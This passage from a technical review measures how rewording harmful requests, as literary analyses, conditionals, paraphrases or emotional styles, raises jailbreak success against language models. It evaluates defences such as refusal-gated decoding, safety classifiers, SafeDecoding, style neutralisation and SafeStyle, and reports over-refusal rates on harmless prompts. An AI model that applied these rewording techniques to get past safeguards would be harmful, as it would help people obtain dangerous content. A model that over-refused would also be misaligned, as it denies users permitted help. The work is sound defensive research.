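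Average ASR on the rewritten prompts was 16.73% for Anthropic's models, 29.24% for MiniMax's, about 42% for OpenAI's and Qwen's, and above 65% for those of several other developers. The gap in ASR between original and rewritten prompts ranged from 14 percentage points for Anthropic to 72.5 for Moonshot AI. Models from the same developer also differed. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini had an ASR of 22.5% and its open-weight gpt-oss-20b 59.5%. Across all models, ASR ranged from 9.2% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) to 81.0% (Gemini 3 Flash Preview).

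The 51-point gap can't be attributed to literary style alone, because the rewritten prompts also conceal their goal. They ask the model to analyze the text, and completing that analysis produces the harmful content. Galisai and colleagues describe the method as both stylistic obfuscation and goal concealment. A model may fail because the form is unfamiliar, because it does not detect the hidden request, or because it is focused on the analysis, and the benchmark does not separate these causes.

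The scoring should also produce more false alarms on the rewritten prompts. Three language models voted on whether each answer was safe, seeing only the answer and not the request, and were told to label doubtful cases unsafe. Refusals are rarely doubtful, but essays that interpret dark stories often are. Similarly, in Nguyen and colleagues' comparison, a language-model judge flagged far more answers to fictional prompts than a trained classifier did.

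The false-alarm formula from the scoring section can estimate how much judge error could matter. If the judges caught every harmful answer but also wrongly flagged 10% of the harmless ones, the true ASR on the rewritten prompts would be about 50%. If they wrongly flagged 30%, it would be about 36%. They would have to wrongly flag more than half of all harmless answers for the true ASR to be as low as the 4% on the original prompts. Judge error could shrink the gap considerably, but it is very unlikely to explain all of it.

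### Grammar alone

Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *Mood Matters*, made a much smaller change, to the grammatical form of requests. They took JailbreakBench's 100 harmful requests and the 100 harmless requests paired with them, all written as commands, and used Llama-3.3-70B to rewrite each in seven other forms: a statement, a conditional (a hypothetical "if" sentence), a noun phrase, a passive question, and active questions in the past, present and future tense. Sixteen open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters answered each harmful version ten times, and a prompt counted as a success if any of the ten answers was harmful.

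The conditional had the highest any-of-ten rate for all 16 models, exceeding the rate for commands by between 15 points (Tulu-3 70B) and 71 points (Apertus 8B). Klerings and colleagues report the worst form for each model, which would normally inflate the result, but a tester who had picked the conditional in advance would have got the same result because it was the worst form every time. Commands also had ten tries, so the comparison is fairer than one between a single prompt and its eleven restyled versions.

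To see what happens to harmless requests, they examined Gemma-2 2B, a small model, with greedy decoding.

| Form of the request | Harmful requests refused (of 100) | Harmless requests refused (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Command (imperative) | 100 | 25 |
| Statement (declarative) | 98 | 30 |
| Passive question | 90 | 8 |
| Present-tense question | 89 | 16 |
| Future-tense question | 88 | 16 |
| Past-tense question | 83 | 17 |
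| Noun phrase | 79 | 13 |
| Conditional | 76 | 8 |

The two forms that drew the most refusals of harmful requests also drew the most over-refusals. This looks partly like the shift in threshold that Gupta and Tanwisuth found with system prompts, but this model was also better at telling harmful from harmless requests when they were phrased as commands. Their measure of this separation, $d'$, is about 2.1 for conditionals and about 3.2 for commands (counting 100 refusals out of 100 as 99.5, since the formula can't handle a perfect score). The over-refusals concern harmless requests that closely resemble harmful ones. In a control test with 60 everyday commands, three larger models refused at most 1%.

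These results seem to contradict SORRY-Bench, where questions drew slightly more refusals than instructions, but the models and scoring differ. SORRY-Bench counts an answer as fulfilment only if it directly helps with the request, and "how would someone write this?" may get an explanation where "write this" would get the finished text. Klerings and colleagues also allowed ten tries, which reveals weaknesses that a single try would usually miss.

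Changing the grammar of a request can change its intent. A past-tense question may be about history, and a conditional one may be idle speculation, so a general answer to either may be appropriate. This matters a lot for refusal rates, since a model that answers a historical question has not failed. It matters less for attack success rate (ASR) if the judge assesses the content of the answer, because dangerous instructions are dangerous however the question was phrased. Klerings and colleagues counted an answer only if WildGuard, a safety classifier, labelled it both compliant and harmful. WildGuard's label matched the human label on 91.7% of 120 hand-checked answers, and in nine of the ten mismatches WildGuard had labelled a compliant answer a refusal. Their figures are therefore more likely to be too low than too high, although Xie and colleagues found much weaker agreement for WildGuard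 on their own data (a kappa of 0.61, against 0.83 for Klerings and colleagues).

### Refusal stability under paraphrase

A model that rarely refuses harmless prompts can still accept one wording of a request and reject another that means the same. Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025) call this inconsistency semantic confusion in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* Their test set, ParaGuard, starts from 2,000 harmless prompts that tend to provoke refusals and adds paraphrases of each, for about 10,000 prompts in all. Automatic filters keep a paraphrase only if it is close enough in meaning to the original, different enough in wording, and neither clearly toxic nor clearly innocuous.

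The measurement has four steps:

1. The model answers every prompt at temperature zero, and a keyword list labels each answer as a refusal or not.
2. For each refused prompt $r$, the software finds the five accepted prompts $a$ that are closest in meaning.
3. It gives each pair a confusion score, $\text{CS}(a,r)$. This is a weighted sum of three differences in how the model processes the two prompts: in the internal representations of their words, in the probabilities it assigns to those words, and in how predictable it finds each prompt as a whole.
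4. The average over the five neighbours is the confusion index of the refused prompt:

$$\text{CI}(r) = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{a} \text{CS}(a,r)$$

The confusion rate is the share of refused prompts whose index reaches a set threshold, and the confusion depth is the standard deviation of the index.

Models that refuse equally often can have very different confusion rates. Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B each refused about 4.7% of the prompts, but their confusion rates were 40.9% and 0.4%. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 7B had similar confusion rates, 41.3% and 47.9%, but refused 6.3% and 59.1% of the prompts.

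It is less clear what these numbers mean for a user. The index rises when a model processes a refused prompt very differently from its accepted neighbours, but such a refusal is arguably less puzzling than one where the processing barely differs. The neighbours come from all the accepted prompts, so a model that refuses most of the set may have no close paraphrase left to compare. The meaning filter requires a cosine similarity of only 0.60, so some "paraphrases" may differ slightly in meaning.

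A simpler measure is the chance that two wordings of the same request get different decisions. If the model refuses $s$ of $k$ wordings, that chance is

$$\frac{2s(k-s)}{k(k-1)}$$

Sensitivity to wording can be measured as the share of pairs of wordings in which the model refuses one and answers the other. With six wordings, this share is 0 if the model refuses all or none of them, 33% if it refuses one, and 60% if it refuses three. The same formula works for harmful requests. When answers are sampled, the tester should first calculate the share for repeated answers to one unchanged wording, because Larsen's results show that labels often change even when the prompt does not. Only the excess over that baseline is due to paraphrasing.

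### Why wording changes refusals

Researchers explain these effects in two main ways. The first is that the examples developers use to teach refusal cover a narrow range of wording, so the model doesn't learn to refuse harmful requests written in other forms. The second is that the model relies on surface cues, treating certain features of wording as signs of harm or harmlessness because they happened to accompany one or the other in training.

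Klerings and colleagues have the most direct evidence for a mismatch. They fine-tuned a base Llama-3.1-8B on ordinary instructions plus safety examples, which made up about 1% of the data. When all the safety examples were commands, the any-of-ten ASR was 0% for commands and 85% for conditionals. When the safety examples came in mixed grammatical forms, the ASR fell to 8% for conditionals but rose to 23% for commands, which now had fewer safety examples.

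Klerings and colleagues also found evidence that surface cues affect refusals. Using a sparse autoencoder on Gemma-2 2B, they found an internal feature that responds to commands. Amplifying it made the model refuse every harmful request it had previously answered, whatever the grammar, while amplifying random features produced refusals about 18% of the time. Amplifying the command feature also made the model refuse roughly half to two-thirds of the harmless requests it had answered. Suppressing the feature undid only 23% of refusals of harmful commands, and only 8% of the refusals became harmful answers, so the model was also using something closer to meaning. A simple classifier on the internal states of several models recognised harmful requests about equally well in all eight forms. Klerings and colleagues take this to show that the models still detect harm when they fail to refuse. But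 the classifier was only about 70% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing, so the detection may not be very sharp in any form.

The two accounts seem to disagree about familiar styles. If mismatch fully explained the failures, unfamiliar wording should be the most dangerous, as the literary rewrites suggest, but Xiao and colleagues linked higher ASR to familiar wording. In the OLMo models, whose tuning data is public, the style patterns that inflated ASR shared more word pairs with that data than the other patterns did. When the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 10,000 harmless instructions that all asked for lists, its ASR on harmful requests for lists rose by 28 points. The rise was 39 points for poems and 57 for legal documents. Harmless fine-tuning often weakens refusals in general, but in a smaller experiment ASR rose most when the harmful requests matched the style of the training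 data.

The balance of examples within each style could explain both patterns. A model tuned on thousands of harmless instructions in one style, and almost no refused ones, learns to answer requests in that style. Commands make up 59% to 87% of prompts in the three tuning collections that Klerings and colleagues examined, yet models refuse harmful commands well because safety examples are often commands too. The rise to 23% when some of those safety examples changed form fits this explanation. So does SafeStyle, Xiao and colleagues' defence, which adds a few safety examples in the same style as the harmless data. Nobody has yet varied the balance directly for many styles at once, so the explanation remains a plausible reading of separate experiments.

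It also doesn't fully explain the failures on literary prompts, which were rare in any kind of training data. Galisai and colleagues attribute those failures partly to competing objectives, meaning that the model's tendency to complete a demanding task outweighs its training to refuse.

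## Keeping refusals reliable while allowing varied answers

The easiest way to keep refusals reliable is to leave the temperature at 1.0 or below and get variety from the prompt, for example with Verbalized Sampling. That may not be enough for a deployer who wants more variety, shows several answers at once or expects requests in unusual styles. The options below are in order of effort, from a quick check before sampling to retraining the model.

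### Refusal-gated decoding

The simplest check is to generate the greedy answer first. If it is a refusal, the software returns it. Otherwise, the software discards it and samples a new answer at the higher temperature. This works, but the model generates two answers for almost every request it accepts. In tests by Howard and colleagues, this raised the median response time by 93% to 99% for requests that the model did not refuse.

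Their method, refusal-gated decoding, uses the same idea but usually stops the greedy answer after a few tokens:

1. The model reads the prompt, and the software stores the result of that work so that later steps can reuse it.
2. The model starts a greedy answer, called the probe. After each token, the software compares the text so far with a list of known refusal openings. The text is compatible if it could still grow into an opening on the list, as "I" could grow into "I cannot", or if it already begins with one.
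3. When the text stops being compatible, the software discards the probe and samples a fresh answer from the original prompt.
4. If the text is still compatible when the answer ends or reaches the length limit, the software returns it as the refusal.

If a user asks for a poem and the greedy answer begins with "The", the probe ends after one token. The model then samples the poem from the start, so the poem's probabilities are exactly those of ordinary sampling. The gate doesn't reduce variety on any prompt it releases.

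The list of openings combines a published set, a few that the researchers wrote by hand, and some that they learned for each model. To learn them, they looked for shared openings among refusals that the first two groups had missed. They kept an opening only if at least 98% of the answers that started with it were refusals. This added 2 to 20 openings per model.

At a temperature of 2.0, the gate raised the average share of greedy refusals preserved from 91.9% to 98.3%, the same share as generating the whole greedy answer first. At least 98.1% of the prompts that the model answered under greedy decoding still went to ordinary sampling, and the median response time for those prompts rose by only 2.2% to 4.3%. These tests limited answers to 128 tokens. The probe takes one to three extra tokens on average regardless of answer length, so the relative delay should be smaller for long stories.

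The gate helps most when users can retry a prompt, because it makes the same decision each time and any refusal it catches comes back unchanged. With the gate, the share of refused prompts that produced at least one coherent non-refusal in ten tries at temperature 2.0 fell from 14.5–38.2%, depending on the model, to 1.5–11.9%.

### Where the gate fails

The gate misses refusals that open with unfamiliar wording. Across the seven models, it allowed sampling for 715 of 8,512 greedy refusals in at least one run. Of these, 37% opened with a deflection such as "I'm here to provide factual information", 26% objected to the request without declining it, and 25% declined in words that weren't on the list.

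Missed refusals matter more for some models than others. The gate missed 20.3% of Qwen2.5-7B's refusals, but most of the sampled answers to those prompts were still refusals, so the gate lost only 4.3% of refusals overall. For Llama-3.1-8B, it missed only 2.5%, but sampling turned 40% of those into non-refusals. A deployer can check for this problem by having a judge label a sample of the released answers. If many are refusals, the gate's list probably lacks some of the model's usual refusal openings.

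The gate also preserves mistaken refusals. At 2.0, the models' answer rates on harmless prompts were 0.2 to 8.1 percentage points lower with the gate than with ordinary sampling. The largest drop was Gemma-4-E4B's on JailbreakBench's harmless prompts, from 76.6% to 68.5%. If a model wrongly refuses a harmless question, asking again might get an answer under ordinary sampling, but with the gate it will usually get the same refusal.

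Making the gate trigger more easily increases refusals of harmless prompts. Howard and colleagues tested such a rule on Llama-3.1-8B. When the greedy answer was about to leave the list, the rule steered it back towards a refusal if refusing tokens had a combined probability of at least 5%. On the WildJailbreak prompts, the share of refusals preserved rose from 98.5% to 99.3%. But on JailbreakBench, the share of all prompts handled as the dataset expects fell from 89.4% to 84.0%. The ordinary gate had already preserved every refusal there, so the drop must come from new refusals of harmless prompts.

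The gate's most important limit is that it can't help when the greedy answer already complies. Llama-3.1-8B refused 73.7% of WildJailbreak's direct harmful requests under greedy decoding and 75.7% with the gate at 2.0, so nearly a quarter were still not refused. A jailbreak prompt that works under greedy decoding would also pass through the gate to sampling. A deployer should therefore measure harmful answers under greedy decoding first.

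A company using a hosted model could approximate the gate with two calls, if the service accepts a temperature of zero. The first would request about ten greedy tokens and, if those did not begin a refusal, the second would sample the answer. Howard and colleagues did not test this version, which would add a network round trip to most requests.

### Reading the model's state, or classifying the prompt

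A variant of the gate often skips the probe. It first estimates how likely greedy decoding is to refuse, using the linear classifier that predicts refusals from the model's internal state. If the estimate is very low, the software samples immediately. If it is very high, the software returns the greedy answer, even when the list of openings would have let the prompt through. Otherwise, it runs the ordinary gate.

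Howard and colleagues trained the classifier on 1,000 prompts per model and set the two cut-offs on another 500. The extra delay fell to between 0% and 0.5%. For six of the seven models, that figure excludes the classifier's computation. For Llama-3.1-8B, they built the classifier into the serving software and measured a delay of 0.2% with its computation included. The variant wasn't always safer than the plain gate. At 2.0, the any-of-ten rate of non-refusals was slightly lower for four models and higher for three, including Gemma-4-12B, where it rose from 1.5% to 3.0%. The variant also needs access to the model's internal states, which hosted services rarely provide.

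The more familiar approach is to screen prompts with a safety classifier. Howard and colleagues compared Llama Guard 4, the 3-billion-parameter Shieldstral, and a truncated polynomial classifier (TPC), which reads the target model's internal state. The target model used greedy decoding for prompts that a classifier flagged and ordinary sampling for the rest.

| Safeguard at temperature 2.0 | Greedy refusals preserved (average) | JailbreakBench prompts answered under greedy decoding that still got ordinary sampling | Extra median response time |
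|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 95.3% | 86–94% | 4.5–18.7% |
| Shieldstral | 97.5% | 47–60% | 1.1–3.1% |
| TPC | 97.3% | 23–39% | 0.6–1.8% |
| Refusal-gated decoding | 98.3% | 98–100% | 2.2–4.3% |
| Gate with internal-state classifier | 98.1% | 98–100% | 0–0.5% |

(The response times are averages over temperatures of 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0.)

The figures for Shieldstral and TPC are probably low because JailbreakBench pairs harmful requests with harmless ones on the same topic, and a classifier that reacts to the topic will flag both. On the more varied WildJailbreak prompts, the same two classifiers left 79% to 92% of answered prompts on ordinary sampling.

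A false alarm in this test reduces variety but doesn't cause an over-refusal, because the user still gets the greedy answer. A deployer could instead block every flagged prompt, which would stop some harmful requests that the model answers under greedy decoding. But on JailbreakBench, blocking with TPC would have refused most of the harmless questions that the models had answered. If a classifier flags too many prompts, the first sign would be near-identical answers to harmless requests on sensitive topics, or refusals of those requests if the deployer blocks flagged prompts.

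### SafeDecoding

SafeDecoding (2024) changes how a model generates the first few tokens of every answer. It requires a second model, an "expert" tuned further for safety. It raises the probability of tokens that the expert considers more likely than the original model does, and lowers the probability of those the expert considers less likely. The original model then samples the rest of the answer as usual.

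Howard and colleagues applied it to the first two tokens of Llama-3.1-8B's answers and let ordinary sampling at 2.0 write the rest.

| Prompt set | Harmful prompts refused, SafeDecoding | Harmful prompts refused, gate | Harmless prompts answered, SafeDecoding | Harmless prompts answered, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | 99.7% | 92.3% | 33.9% | 86.4% |
| XSTest | 98.1% | 96.3% | 56.2% | 86.5% |
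| WildJailbreak | 93.4% | 75.7% | 70.9% | 91.9% |

SafeDecoding refuses many harmful requests that the model would otherwise answer, which the gate can't do, but it also refuses a great many harmless ones. Gupta and Tanwisuth's measure of separation, $d'$, is about 2.1 for both methods on WildJailbreak. On XSTest it is about 2.2 for SafeDecoding and 2.9 for the gate. So SafeDecoding mostly lowered the threshold for refusing, much as a cautious system prompt does, and did not make the model better at recognising harm.

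This result may understate what SafeDecoding can do, since the only suitable expert was built for Llama 3, an earlier version of the model. No compatible expert existed for the other six models. SafeDecoding also reduced variety in this test because the software always chose the top-scoring token for the first two positions. Every answer to a given prompt therefore started with the same two tokens, even when the prompt was a harmless request for a story.

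Average response time can hide an increase in refusals. SafeDecoding was 4% slower than ordinary sampling on average, but it took only about 30% of the usual time on JailbreakBench prompts that the model normally answers. This is because the model refused about 63% of those prompts, and refusals are short. A sudden drop in answer length on harmless prompts is therefore a warning sign that the model may be refusing too often.

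### Neutralising the style of requests

Decoding safeguards don't help when a request's wording already gets the model to comply. Panda and Rai tested a remedy in which a second model (GPT-4.1) rewrites each request in a plain style, trying to keep its meaning, before the target model receives it. The table shows the ASR averaged over their 16 models, calculated from the published results.

| Prompt set | Original wording | Rewritten in emotional or social styles | The same after neutralisation |
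|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 10.4% | 36.1% | 11.0% |
| MultiJail | 4.9% | 28.8% | 7.6% |
| "Do Anything Now" collection | 32.1% | 48.7% | 5.7% |

On the first two sets, neutralisation brought the ASR nearly back to its level for the original wording. On the "Do Anything Now" prompts, the ASR fell far below that level, presumably because the rewriting also removed the jailbreak framing. The method can't make a weak model safe. The smallest model tested, with half a billion parameters, still gave harmful answers to 33% of the neutralised HarmBench requests.

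Panda and Rai present the drop as causal evidence that style drives the jailbreaks. This is plausible but uncertain, because GPT-4.1 is trained to avoid harm and may have softened or dropped the harmful part of some requests. They also don't say whether the neutralised scores combine eleven versions of each request, as the restyled scores seem to. If the neutralised scores come from one version each, some of the drop is due to having fewer tries.

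Their main results include no harmless requests and no response times, so the drawbacks described here are inferred. Every message needs an extra model call, which must finish before the answer can begin. Rewriting also discards tone that a user may care about. "Write a condolence note for my gruff old neighbour, he'd hate anything soppy" is mostly style, and a neutral version would lose much of what the writer wanted. Rewriting could also weaken refusals, since Golchin and Wetter found that models answered far more harmful requests once it had removed the cues that signalled a bad purpose. A deployer can check for lost tone and lost cues by comparing a sample of messages with their rewritten versions.

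### SafeStyle

Fine-tuning a model on harmless examples in a particular style can weaken its refusals in that style. SafeStyle, a defence from Xiao and colleagues for companies that fine-tune models this way, adds safety examples in the same style. If the training data consist of requests for poems, the safety examples are harmful requests for poems, each with a safe response.

They used only 50 safety examples with 10,000 ordinary ones. Adding more lowered the ASR further but made the model worse at the new style. The table shows the percentage-point change in ASR on harmful requests for poems after fine-tuning on poems.

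| Model | No safeguard | Safety system prompt added only in use | Ordinary safety examples | SafeStyle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | +29.1 | +22.7 | +8.0 | −5.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +39.4 | +11.2 | +16.6 | −1.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | +28.2 | +2.1 | +19.4 | −0.6 |

Ordinary safety examples come in mixed styles, so they protect less well when a model is fine-tuned on poems. Matching their style to the fine-tuning data mattered much less when those data were also mixed. After training on Dolly-15K, a general set of instructions, Llama-3.1-8B's ASR rose by 41.6 points with no safeguard, fell by 3.7 with ordinary safety examples and fell by 4.5 with SafeStyle. SafeStyle is therefore most useful when the training data share one distinctive format.

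This safeguard adds no delay when the model is in use, and the fine-tuned models adapted to their new styles about as well as with the other safeguards. Those quality scores come from ordinary instructions, so they don't measure whether the models refuse more harmless requests that look harmful. The study measured neither output diversity nor the effect of repeated tries. A deployer should test the same harmful requests in the house style and in plain wording, before and after fine-tuning, and treat a drop in refusals only in the house style as a warning sign.

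### Training without the stock refusal

In their September 2026 study, Kim and Kim tested deleting the stock statement from safety examples and, less drastically, replacing it with 15 hand-written variants, some formal, some brief and some sympathetic. The table covers Llama-3.1-8B and includes OKTest as a second set of harmless questions that look harmful.

| Form of the safety examples | Complied with AdvBench (harmful) | Complied with MaliciousInstruct (harmful) | Complied with XSTest (harmless) | Complied with OKTest (harmless) |
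|---|---|---|---|---|
| One stock statement, then the reason | 2% | 2% | 39% | 41% |
| "Thank you for asking!", then the reason | 2% | 4% | 44% | 46% |
| One of 15 varied statements, then the reason | 2% | 2% | 55% | 55% |
| The reason alone | 2% | 6% | 71% | 60% |
| The reason alone, naming the specific request | 4% | 5% | 80% | 72% |

Varied phrasing recovered about half of the lost compliance on XSTest and nearly three quarters on OKTest, without any measured rise in harmful compliance. The most surprising result is in the second row, where a friendly fixed opening with no refusal in it still left the model far more over-cautious than the reason alone did. This suggests part of the over-caution comes from starting every safety example the same way, whatever the wording.

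The explanation seems to matter more for safety than the stock statement. On four other sets of harmful prompts, including HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, Llama-3.1-8B complied with an average of 20% of prompts after training on the explanation alone, 21% after training on both parts and 25% after training on the statement alone. Removing the statement had no consistent effect on general abilities such as arithmetic and common-sense reasoning.

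Kim and Kim used greedy decoding throughout, so we don't know how well these refusals hold up under sampling. Sampling could weaken them because, on harmful and harmful-looking prompts, the model's first-token probabilities were more spread out without stock statements than with them. This makes sampling more likely to start the answer with a token other than the most likely one. Many of those alternatives may still lead to a refusal, as happened with Qwen2.5-7B, but nobody has measured this for these models.

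Varied refusals may also conflict with refusal-gated decoding. The gate depends on refusals that start in a few predictable ways, and it missed the most for Qwen2.5-7B, which often deflects. For a model trained to begin refusals with "It is highly illegal and dangerous", the gate would need a new list of openings, some of which might also begin acceptable answers. The classifier that uses internal states doesn't need stock phrases and may suit such a model better. Either way, a deployer should retest the gate after changing how the model refuses.

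### Two worked choices

The two deployments and all the numbers and thresholds here are illustrative. Both companies run an open model on their own machines, so they can change how it decodes.

| Choice | Story-writing tool | General assistant |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | An imaginative storyteller, with an explicit rule about what to decline even in fiction | Plain instructions on what to answer and what to decline, with no persona |
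| Temperature | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Answers shown | Four story ideas, requested together in one reply | One, with up to four retries |
| Safeguard | Refusal-gated decoding, and a classifier that reads each idea | A classifier that reads each answer, with no gate at first |
| Result that would reverse the choice | Harmful ideas in more than 2% of replies to harmful requests | Five tries produce a harmful answer for at least 1 percentage point more prompts than one try does |

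The story tool gets its variety from the request for four ideas, so it doesn't need a temperature above 1.0. The gate runs once for all four ideas and doesn't change accepted requests. Style neutralisation would be a poor fit because users come to the tool for style. The classifier covers harmful requests that the model answers under greedy decoding, which the gate can't stop.

To test the gate, the company writes 400 harmful requests as story ideas and runs them with and without the gate, keeping the classifier off. Suppose greedy decoding refuses 340 of them. Without the gate, 14 of those 340 produce at least one harmful idea, and with it 3 do. The other 60 requests get past greedy decoding, and 30 of them produce harmful ideas with or without the gate. The number of requests that produce harmful ideas falls from 44 to 33, or from 11% to about 8%, still well above the 2% limit.

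In that case the gate is working, but it can't prevent 30 of the 33 remaining failures. The company should test whether the classifier catches them, and try a plainer system prompt in case the storyteller persona is causing them. If neither works, it needs a different model. If only 2 of the 60 requests had produced harmful ideas, the gate would have cut total failures from 16 to 5, or from 4% to about 1%, and the company could have kept its original choice.

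The company should also run 400 harmless but dark story requests, such as murder mysteries and war stories. If the gate lowers the share of these requests that get a usable story by more than 3 percentage points, it may be keeping too many mistaken refusals.

The general assistant shows one answer at a temperature that barely changes overall refusal rates, so the gate would help less. It would also make mistaken refusals harder to get past, which matters more for an assistant that handles everyday questions about medicines, locks and kitchen knives. But users can retry, so the company samples five answers to each of 500 harmful prompts. If 5 prompts give a harmful answer on the first try and 7 do within five tries, the rate rises by 0.4 percentage points and the company leaves the gate off. If 15 do within five tries, the rate rises by 2 points and the gate is worth testing.

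Suppose the company then finds that the gate would prevent 8 of those 15 failures. It also tests 500 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. The model refuses 30 of them under greedy decoding, but 18 of those 30 get a useful answer within five ordinary tries. The gate would block most of those 18 answers to prevent 8 harmful ones. Someone should read the 8 harmful answers before deciding whether that is a good trade. If they are mildly rude jokes, the company can leave the gate off. If they give real help with a serious crime, it should turn the gate on and then work on the mistaken refusals, perhaps by retraining with more varied refusals.
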